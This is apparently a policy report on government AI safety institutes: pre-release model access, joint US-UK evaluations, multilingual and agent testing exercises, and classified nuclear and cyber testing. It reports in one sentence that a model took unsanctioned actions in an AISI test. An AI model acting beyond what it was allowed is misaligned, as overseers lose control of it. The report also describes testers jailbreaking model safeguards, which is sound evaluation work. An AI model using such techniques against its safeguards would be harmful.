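The 17 days usually given for the episode are the time between the two newspaper reports, and the restriction probably lasted longer. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when de Zoete wrote his letter, and nobody has published the date the White House made or withdrew its request.

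### Which models did AISI get?

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Apparently, since it worked with Anthropic before the launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | from 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | by September, to US organisations | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Not known |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not known |
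| GPT-6.2 Astra | mid-November | Yes |

Only one refusal is certain, and there is no confirmed case of OpenAI withholding anything. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated the launches of 22 September as a second blow to AISI within a month, but neither company had confirmed withholding those models.

The reason for the one refusal is not certain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1. Politico reported only that the company appeared to have followed the request. Anthropic may have had other reasons, since Mythos 5 had taken most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test and AISI was still tightening its controls in September. But Anthropic's announcement mentioned only its coordination with the US government, which makes the request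 the more likely explanation.

The export rules probably did not stop Anthropic from sharing the model. Lutnick's letter of 30 June had removed the licence requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and no new requirement is publicly known. If so, a request with no legal force was enough to stop the company. The request came three months after the government had shown that it could shut down Anthropic's best product worldwide, and while the company was still in dispute with the Pentagon.

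### Why did the White House want to go first?

The senior official gave Politico two reasons, Mint reported: the developers are "American companies", and the White House wanted to review the models and make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. The security reason makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software helps whoever has it first, whether to repair the flaws or exploit them. Even a friendly government might learn of flaws in American networks that Washington would rather repair in private.

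A rule based on this reason has no clear end date, though. A test takes days or weeks, but securing a government's computers can take far longer. When Narayan announced the reversal, he said that two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that officials were working to patch them faster. If AISI had to wait until the Americans had finished a similar but larger job, it would often get a model after its release or not at all.

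The official also told Politico that the White House had followed this policy with "every new frontier model". This seems to conflict with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Both could be true if American officials tested Astra first and then allowed OpenAI to share it. OpenAI had warned in August that the model might reach its "critical" cyber level, so the US government had time and good reason to look at it. Alternatively, the policy might have begun after Astra, and the official might have made it sound older than it was. Bloomberg called it a change of policy, which supports this second explanation. Anthropic's work on Fable 5 with both governments before the June launch is also easier to explain if no such rule existed then.

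Whether the rule already applied to Astra matters to the allies. If it did, AISI could still test a model in time under the rule and lost only part of its preparation period. If the rule came later, the only known example of how it worked is Mythos 5.1, for which AISI got nothing.

The British government did not criticise the request. Officials played down its impact, and a spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic, Business Standard reported. The spokesperson added that no country could tackle the risks of AI alone. De Zoete had similarly stressed in the letter that AISI could test a range of models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. This defence is reasonable when several companies have similar models, but it is weaker for a model that is ahead of the others, because early testing is most valuable for such models.

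### How firm is the reversal?

Nearly everything known about the reversal comes from the British side, and no written terms are public. According to the Telegraph, American developers can give AISI early access to their models without getting into trouble with the administration, but they are not required to.

When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was very confident that AISI would be able to test the "latest generation" of models but made no promise about later ones.

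Britain regained access through personal diplomacy, which is another reason for caution. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a summit that King Charles III held in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, where ministers could talk to technology executives. This diplomacy worked quickly, but it left no agreement that a later British government could cite, and Canada and Australia could not easily copy it. Reports of the reversal mention only Britain, and neither Canada nor Australia appears to have asked for the same treatment.

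Britain is also asking Washington for access while campaigning for rules that Trump opposes. Burnham told world leaders in September that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The White House has not publicly linked the two issues, but it could use AISI's access as a bargaining chip if the dispute worsened.

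The best evidence that the reversal is real is that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra to AISI before the model's November launch. AISI plans to run the same cyber test on other companies' models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor AISI has announced that AISI has received Mythos 5.1 or any unreleased Anthropic model since the reversal. A published test of such a model would remove much of the doubt.

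### What developers gain from sharing

Developers get free work from people who are hard to hire, such as the AISI specialists who tested OpenAI's biological safeguards. A company preparing a launch can use this help even if it cares little about government oversight.

Developers also gain evidence that they have been careful. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June, it cited its pre-launch work with the US and British governments. This did not stop the Commerce Department, but it may still have helped Anthropic with customers, investors and journalists.

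Goodwill is another reason for developers to share unreleased models with Britain. Some British politicians have pressed Burnham to regulate American developers more strictly, and a company that already lets AISI test its models can argue that a law is unnecessary. Britain is also a customer and partner. On 26 October, two weeks after the reversal, the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to defend against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* lists £100 million in credits and computing from OpenAI, up to £100 million in credits and support from Anthropic, and trusted access to models from both. The offer suggests that neither company wants to distance itself from the British government, although credits for a company's own services cost it less than their face value. But the laboratory will be a non-profit organisation separate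 from AISI, and the offer doesn't mention unreleased models.

Britain's position between the two leading AI powers also helps. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that the country has an independence of spirit and a voice in international debates, though it does not lead the field, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October that the UK was the best nation to lead global AI regulation. Executives who expect some international rules may prefer that a government they know drafts them first.

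### What might make them refuse

Sharing a model takes time shortly before a launch, when developers have little to spare. They have to prepare special versions of the model, answer questions and perhaps deal with an unwelcome finding. Each additional tester also adds a risk that somebody will leak or mishandle the model. Developers therefore have a reason to limit the number of governments they work with, and Canada and Australia would be asking for access after Britain and the US had already done so.

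The larger risk for American developers is conflict with their own government. The Commerce Department can quickly cut off a developer's foreign customers, while a developer that annoys AISI might face awkward questions from a parliamentary committee. When the two governments disagree, an American company will nearly always side with the US government. A foreign law compelling access would not solve this problem, because the developer might then be unable to obey both governments.

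If no US body tested their models, developers would find AISI's work more valuable, since it would be the only state examination they could cite. They would also still have the commercial reasons to cooperate. But a developer might find it awkward to give a powerful cyber model to a foreign government when nobody in its own government had examined it, and members of Congress would surely ask why. Anthropic called in June for the US to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, so at least one developer wants oversight from its own government and would probably not regard AISI as a full substitute.

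Developers would probably continue to share ordinary upgrades with AISI but hesitate to share models with the most dangerous new abilities. Mythos 5.1 is consistent with this, since Anthropic had restricted it even within the United States.

### Has anything changed since October?

Burnham has asked developers for more openness but has not required it. On 30 November he called for international agreement on four "guardrails", including checks by independent experts on whether developers are managing the risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also offers developers AISI's help with independent evaluation, and other countries AISI's expertise. Burnham hopes that governments will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027. AISI's access to models will probably remain voluntary at least until then.

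His offer to other countries could help Canada and Australia, which might learn about a model from AISI without getting it themselves. But it could make it harder for AISI to keep its own access. A White House that worries about one foreign government seeing a model early will worry more if that government passes what it learns to many others. AISI could reduce this problem by sharing test methods widely but findings about unreleased models only with close allies.

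On 4 December the King held a second gathering, this time at Buckingham Palace, with representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Ditchley Foundation, which helped organise the discussions, published ten principles for responsible AI that describe "prudence at the frontier" as common sense and call for technology that is safe, honest and transparent by design. The foundation said the principles were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Press accounts of the event report no pledge to give governments unreleased models. The September meeting may have helped AISI more, because it gave ministers a chance to raise a specific problem.

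Another announcement could be more useful to testers. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that on 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would delay the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. He did not say the delay was for outside testers, but six weeks would be long enough for an American test followed by a British one, so a developer that wants both can find the time.

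### If the US institute closed, shrank or stopped cooperating

If the US institute closed and the White House brought back its rule that Americans must test first, another office would have to clear models for the allies, and nobody has said which one. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request, but it would need somebody to do the testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security is separate from the institute and would keep its legal power to block a model, but its job is to license exports. The White House's Super Intelligence Force might give the task to the intelligence agencies or the Pentagon.

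If no office took over the tests, AISI's access would depend on whether the White House still insisted on them. If it did, AISI might wait indefinitely, or an official might decide case by case without test results. If it did not, the decision would return to the developers, and AISI would be in about the same position as before September. The allies should therefore care less about whether the US institute survives than about whether some American office can approve access quickly.

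If a rule required developers to let the US institute test first, staff cuts there could delay allied testing. Suppose a developer finishes a model three weeks before launch and the American test takes two weeks. AISI then has one week, which is about what it had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If staff cuts stretch the American test to three weeks, AISI has no time left, even though nobody has refused it access. The developer could avoid this by giving the model to both governments at once, as Anthropic apparently did with Fable 5, but the rule would forbid it. The risk of delay alone would give the allies a reason to want the US institute well staffed.

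In September, the US government kept testing models but stopped cooperating with its allies. At least one developer followed the government's wishes without a legal order, and the UK, which has the best-funded institute in the world, lost access to an important model. Reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but "American companies" also describes Microsoft, xAI and the owner of Google DeepMind. The allies could still test released models, including the public version of a new one from its first day on sale. A repeat of the June order would end that access too, for the Canadian and Australian institutes as well as the British one.

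## What have joint tests between the institutes achieved?

Joint tests have taught the institutes a lot about measurement, but they provide little evidence that the UK, Canadian and Australian institutes could replace the US one. The American and British institutes tested two unreleased models together in late 2024. Canada and Australia have since joined larger exercises, but every model the organisers named was already public.

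### Two unreleased models in late 2024

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, after both institutes had tested it for what they called a limited period. They ran "separate but complementary tests", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Each institute used its own staff and tasks, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. They gave Anthropic their first findings before the release and published a report four weeks after it.

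The joint tests by the US and UK institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The US institute mostly adapted public benchmarks. For biology it used LAB-Bench, which has multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. For cyber it used Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions. For software it used MLAgentBench, in which a model tries to improve another machine-learning model.

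The UK institute relied more on private tasks, with 32 of its 47 cyber challenges written privately by its own and outside experts. On a few challenges, its staff also gave Claude hints or corrected its steps to find out how much human help it needed. In one challenge with three vulnerabilities, which an automated score would have recorded only as a failure, Claude consistently found two but could not complete the central part of the attack even with hints.

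The institutes divided the work in a similar way for OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, but they did not test its safeguards. OpenAI gave them an early version that had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. They adapted their software to help it recover from these errors, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a better-tuned version might score higher. Testers often face this problem before a release, because the developer may still be changing the model.

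The table shows the main published scores. In the cyber rows, a model gets credit for a challenge if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The comparison models were already available, and for o1 they include the upgraded Claude.

| Tester and tasks | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
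| UK: cyber, "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber, "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The institutes give o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in their summary but 36% in their detailed results. The summary is probably right, because six of the 13 tasks at that level is 46%, while no whole number of tasks gives 36%.

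### Did the two institutes disagree?

On cyber, both institutes found the upgraded Claude about as capable as the best older model, since the scores differed by only one task in each test. In the American test, the upgraded Claude solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5%) and the best older model solved 14 (35%). In the British test, the upgraded Claude solved five of 14 apprentice-level tasks (36%) and the best older model solved four (29%).

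The two institutes' results differed more clearly for o1. In the US test, it solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them could. In the UK test, it did worse than the upgraded Claude on the easier tasks and solved nothing new in finding or exploiting vulnerabilities. With only its own institute's results, the US government might have concluded that OpenAI had made a notable advance in cyber, while the UK government might have seen no advance. Together, the results suggest that o1 was better at cryptography specifically, though three challenges are weak evidence even for that.

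Some of the differences came from changes in method rather than from the models. The US institute scored the upgraded Claude at 57% on MLAgentBench in the first report but no higher than 49% in the second. Between the reports, the institute raised the number of steps the agent could take but limited its tools' total running time to two hours. It's not clear whether the time limit caused the drop, but the drop is larger than most of the gaps between models in the table.

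The US and UK institutes both found that they could get past the upgraded Claude's safeguards. The US institute used publicly known jailbreaks and succeeded in most cases. The UK institute used both public and private jailbreaks and routinely succeeded. Because the two teams used different attacks, their matching results are stronger evidence than either result alone.

Only the US institute published its findings on biology. The UK institute also tested both models' biological capabilities but withheld its results. In the US tests, the upgraded Claude scored well below human experts on most sets of questions, but with software tools it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. For o1, the US institute also turned 200 multiple-choice questions into open ones, and scores generally fell. Some of the models' success on the original questions had probably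 come from ruling out wrong answers.

Neither report recommended for or against release.

### Working in parallel after 2024

The two institutes kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but often on different things. In 2025, for example, the US institute examined ChatGPT Agent while the UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

In this later work, the two teams covered more by examining different things. But the developers' accounts of it do not allow the kind of comparison possible for o1, where two institutes asked similar questions and got different answers. If one team misjudged the safeguards it examined, the other could not have noticed.

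The institutes have also continued to share methods. They wrote a joint paper on how to analyse test logs, and the Network recommends the paper to evaluators in its 2026 guidance.

### The Network begins with school mathematics

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the meeting, where NIST's *FACT SHEET* presented the Network's first joint test as one of its early achievements.

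The American, British and Singaporean institutes had led that test in October and November, with input from the other members. They used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could already download. They chose public benchmarks, including two they knew were probably too easy, because they wanted to practise testing together and did not expect to learn anything new about the model.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. When they shared their code and read the model's answers together, they found that they had extracted the final answers differently and set different limits on the length of its responses. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from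 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The US institute asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the US test, compared with 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's, which both used basic instructions. The US score is closer to what a determined user could get out of the model, and the other two are closer to what a casual user would get. Two institutes could therefore give their governments quite different impressions of the same model unless they explained which kind of use they had tried to measure.

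The US institute alone ran a third benchmark, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, for which there is less training data. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered the scores in the other languages. The members concluded that they should work with native speakers, and language became the main subject of their next exercise.

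### Ten languages in February 2025

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise that the Network published on 10 February 2025. The members tested two open-weight models that were already public, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They produced 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards.

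Singapore ran these tests in every language, and another language model graded the answers. Its grades looked fairly similar across languages, but people who knew the languages checked the grades and found errors in several languages, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. An institute that relied on the automatic grades would have been too confident about how well the safeguards worked in those languages. The human checks were also limited, because each language had only one run and some had few reviewers.

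The UK institute ran the cyber tests, which used Cybench and an internal French benchmark and totalled more than 130,000 prompts. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on instructions for the model beforehand, so the results were quicker to review than in November.

Published accounts differ on the American role. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States as a participant. But the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits the US with "input and analysis" on the cyber tests. The US institute therefore contributed something, but it no longer led the work. The exercise ended three weeks after President Trump took office, so much of the American contribution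 may predate his inauguration.

### Agents in July 2025

The Network's third exercise, its largest so far, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cyberattacks. Neither UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* nor the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names the United States as a participant. The United States seems to have dropped out of the joint tests by July 2025, though not out of the Network.

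The part on fraud and leaks had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two unnamed models acted as agents, and two others judged whether the agents behaved safely. The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. In the best language for each model, one passed 57% and the other 35%. Pass rates had reached about 99% in an earlier exercise, when models only had to answer questions. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop suggests that a model that answers safely may still act unsafely when it has tools.

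The AI judges were not reliable enough to replace people. One disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. An institute that used such judges to save staff time would still need people to check a sample of their decisions.

For the cyber part, teams from the UK, the European Union and Australia ran two public benchmarks on two open-source models, each team changing different settings to see which affected the results. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned that this might not be true of more capable models, and it later found large gains from bigger budgets in its own cyber ranges. The teams also found that the models had hit faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved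 in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

### What the exercises say about Canada and Australia

| Exercise | Models | Already public? | Who ran the tests? | American role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | US, UK and Singapore | One of three leaders |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Yes | Singapore and the UK, with some repeats by Australia and Japan | Input and analysis on cyber |
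| July 2025: fraud and leaks | Two open, two closed, all unnamed | Open ones yes, closed ones not stated | Singapore, with variations by other members | None listed |
| July 2025: cyber | Two open, unnamed | Yes | UK, European Union and Australia | None listed |

Australia did more of the testing than its small budget might suggest. It repeated the Mandarin tests in February and ran cyber tests on agents in July. But Australia did not announce an institute until that November, and it drew on researchers from CSIRO, the Gradient Institute, a university and two private companies. The exercises are therefore better evidence of expertise in Australia than in its institute. Canada translated tasks, checked results in its language and read the agents' transcripts in July. These are useful skills for an evaluation, but the published accounts do not credit Canada with running the tests.

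Testing a public model also leaves out the hardest parts of testing before release. The members did not have to keep a model secret, finish before a launch or persuade a developer to share anything. They also had time to correct mistakes. In November 2024 three institutes met weekly to plan and compare their tests, and they spent some of that time finding out why their results on school mathematics differed. An institute that had a new model for only a week might have to report a wrong score because it had no time to find the error.

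### A new name and a guide for evaluators

The Network met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. It dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the name change to the Network's priorities and the pace of AI development. The US institute had removed "safety" from its name six months earlier.

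The US stayed in the Network and hosted the San Diego meeting. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST added that the members' early agreement reflected much of the US institute's own work. This gives the US a reason to stay, because a method that ten governments share is more likely to become an international standard. But the US can help write shared guidance without testing models with anyone.

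In February 2026 the members published the points they agreed on, including that evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, report how uncertain their results are, and check transcripts for faults. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists what they had not settled, including whether a test should start from a risk model and how much detail to publish. Both questions matter if one institute is to take over another's work. A government used to tests of particular threats may not get what it needs from an institute that measures general ability.

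The members completed their first guide to best practice in 2026 and met again in Seoul. The guide is meant mainly for private and other outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. One of its rules is to divide the test questions into three separate groups. Evaluators first look at a handful to see how the model behaves, then use most of the rest to adjust their instructions, and keep the last 20% to 30% for the final score. Using the same questions to adjust the instructions and calculate the final score would probably make the score too high.

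The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves out much of what a release test needs, including attacks on safeguards, agent tasks, expert assessments and human uplift studies. It also does not explain how to build new tests or interpret results, and it refers evaluators to other publications for several of these subjects. An institute that followed the guide could run a sound set of questions on a model, but would still have to learn the harder work from an experienced team. The members plan to write about agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That account of the Seoul meeting still lists the US as a member but does not name the countries that attended.

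### What does a second tester add?

Suppose a second institute had repeated the British test of Claude Mythos Preview, which finished a cyber range in three of ten attempts. Three in ten is 30%, but with so few attempts the true success rate could be much higher or lower. Statisticians often describe this uncertainty with a 95% Wilson interval. If they calculated such intervals for many experiments, about 95% of them would contain the true rate. For an observed success rate p in n attempts, with z equal to 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

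(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. If the second institute also had three successes in ten attempts, the combined result would be six in 20 and the interval would run from about 15% to 52%, which is roughly a quarter narrower. The model might still succeed about half the time or only about one time in seven. The first institute could have narrowed the interval just as much by running the test ten more times itself.

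Extra attempts help even less when the aim is to measure a general skill. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 26.5% of its attempts across the 40 Cybench challenges, and the US institute gave a standard error (a usual measure of uncertainty) of 6.6 percentage points. The model solved eight challenges on every attempt, five on some attempts and 27 on none. Luck from one attempt to the next therefore explains very little of the uncertainty, since by itself it would produce a standard error of about 0.8 points.

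Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of challenges. A different 40 might have included more that the model could solve. If a second institute doubled the attempts at the same challenges, the standard error would stay at about 6.6 points, but adding 40 new, similar challenges would reduce it to about 4.7.

New tasks can also reveal mistakes that repeating old ones cannot. "Zero Energy", the UK institute's hardest cyber range, had a misconfigured router that its reviewers missed. Another institute running the same range would have repeated the error, but a range built by a separate team would probably not have contained it. Private tasks also help detect contamination, where a model scores well because it saw the answers during training. In 2024 the UK institute found that the upgraded Claude did slightly worse on the institute's private challenges than on the public ones.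 Contamination could explain this, but there were too few tasks to be sure.

Two institutes still need some tasks in common. When they use entirely different ones, as they did for o1, they can't easily tell whether a disagreement comes from the tasks, the supporting software or chance. The error in Singapore's mathematics score was found because three institutes had run the same benchmark. A small shared set would let institutes check that their equipment gives the same answer, leaving the rest of their time for their own tasks.

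If the US institute stopped testing, the UK institute could easily run the American benchmarks from 2024, because they were public. Replacing the people who interpreted the results would be harder. For o1, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts and judged how realistic the challenges were. The US institute may also have built private tasks since then, which the UK could use only if the Americans shared them before stopping.

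Losing the US institute's tests would matter most in biology. The US and UK institutes both tested models' biological capabilities in 2024, but only the US institute published its results. If the UK institute kept withholding its own, outsiders would have no government results on an unreleased model's biological capabilities, and the British government would have no other team's results to compare with its own.

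Canada or Australia could take on part of this checking role, but they would need their own test tasks as well as access to the models. In the published accounts, they have mostly translated, run or checked tests that others designed. France, another member of the Network, has already supplied an internal cyber benchmark for others to use.

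## Which tests depend on classified knowledge?

Nuclear tests depend most on classified knowledge. Chemical and biological tests need it for some questions. Cyber testers can do much of their work without it, but they often have to keep their results secret. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department and its laboratories hold most of this knowledge, so much of the classified testing could continue without the US institute. Britain has similar agencies for all these risks, and Canada and Australia have them for all except nuclear weapons.

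### Why would a tester need secrets?

The most informative questions about a weapon are those whose answers would remove a real obstacle to building it. Governments keep some of these obstacles secret, so testers who know only the published literature can't ask about them. Those testers can ask about the published obstacles, but a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger.

Testers also have to judge whether the model's answers are correct. A model writes a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and a physicist without access to classified information can't check a claim about weapon design that no published source covers. Someone with access can check it, but telling the developer that the model was right would confirm the classified information. Even the list of questions is sensitive, because it shows which steps the government thinks matter.

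American law makes it harder to test models for knowledge of nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 counts information about their design and manufacture as "restricted data" wherever it comes from, unless the government has declassified it. On a strict reading, a model could generate restricted data that its developer's staff are not allowed to see.

Testers can't enter classified questions into a model on a developer's ordinary servers, so the model has to run on a classified network. At least one developer, OpenAI, has allowed this. Los Alamos National Laboratory was running its models on a classified supercomputer in August 2025, according to *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. The laboratory was using the models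 for research, not testing their safety.

Chemical and biological tests can rely more on public science, and a biologist without a security clearance can judge many of a model's answers. But defence laboratories know more about what works in practice, and intelligence about would-be attackers helps testers choose their questions.

In cyber, testers can build their own network, as the UK institute did for Zero Energy. They need classified knowledge when they test a model against real government systems or compare it with an intelligence agency's own tools. American intelligence agencies and Anthropic tested Mythos against real government systems in 2026. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An anonymous official was more cautious, telling the Associated Press that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within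 hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time (NDTV, *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*). The government has good reason to keep the details secret at least until it has repaired the flaws.

Nuclear results can be dangerous to publish even when they reveal no flaw in a government's systems. A would-be proliferator could use a published score to choose which model to try. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns of "information and attention hazards" in its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, and releases material on the subject only after expert review.

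### Who does the classified testing in the United States?

Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, divided AI testing between agencies. The US institute was to lead unclassified tests of every risk except nuclear. The NSA was to develop rapid classified tests of cyber abilities, and the Energy Department, mainly through NNSA, was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. For classified chemical and biological tests, Biden asked only for a plan and a pilot project at the Energy Department. He also wanted safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development.

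The agencies work together in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the US institute founded in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, including the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. They are supposed to jointly develop tests, assess risks and run exercises in which they attack models.

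TRAINS covers nuclear risks, which the institute's own national security tests leave out. The institute chairs the group and gives it access to models. The institute's memorandums with developers waive terms of service that would forbid testers to jailbreak a model, according to slides by NIST (2026). When NIST announced the May 2026 agreements, which allow classified testing, it did not say how many of the institute's evaluations had taken place in classified environments.

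Since June 2026 the NSA has had a way to access models without going through the institute. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". NIST is only one of several bodies that the three agencies must consult.

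The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that his agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not establish whether the programme was fully operating. A few weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The White House framework is confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part.

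This secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside validation. An allied institute could check the NSA's work, but only if the NSA showed it the benchmark.

### The nuclear agency's work with Anthropic

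NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet. Its experts tried to get the model to share dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

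After a year of these tests, the two organisations built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that the company's staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined it in response.

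Anthropic reports that in testing the classifier caught 94.8% of harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and was right 96.2% of the time. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Harmful conversations are rare in real use, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than real cases. Some false alarms did occur after deployment, when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

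The project shows that a government can use classified knowledge without sharing it. Anthropic received a list of warning signs but not the classified reasons for them. An ally could use such a list too, although it would not know what NNSA had left out.

NNSA's current role is less clear. The Department of Energy's undated page *AI* says the department leads the government's nuclear and radiological tests of frontier models through NNSA. Anthropic said in 2025 that the evaluations were continuing, but later listed the classifier among the "past projects" of its partnership with the department. The testing could be continuing even if the classifier is finished. These sources don't show whether NNSA has tested the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

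NNSA may also lack equipment. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* says limited computing infrastructure prevents NNSA from quickly evaluating models for nuclear threats. The fund, which pays for federal technology upgrades, is providing $28.4 million, but the money also covers other systems, including one for monitoring wildfires. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced a House bill that would require NNSA to set up a nuclear evaluation programme for AI, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). Its sponsors may want a new programme or a firmer legal basis for existing work.

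### What would outlast the US institute?

If the US institute closed, testing models for nuclear risks would probably be affected least. NNSA was working with Anthropic seven months before TRAINS existed, and it has its own experts and laboratories. Classified cyber testing should continue too, since the White House has now given the NSA its own instructions.

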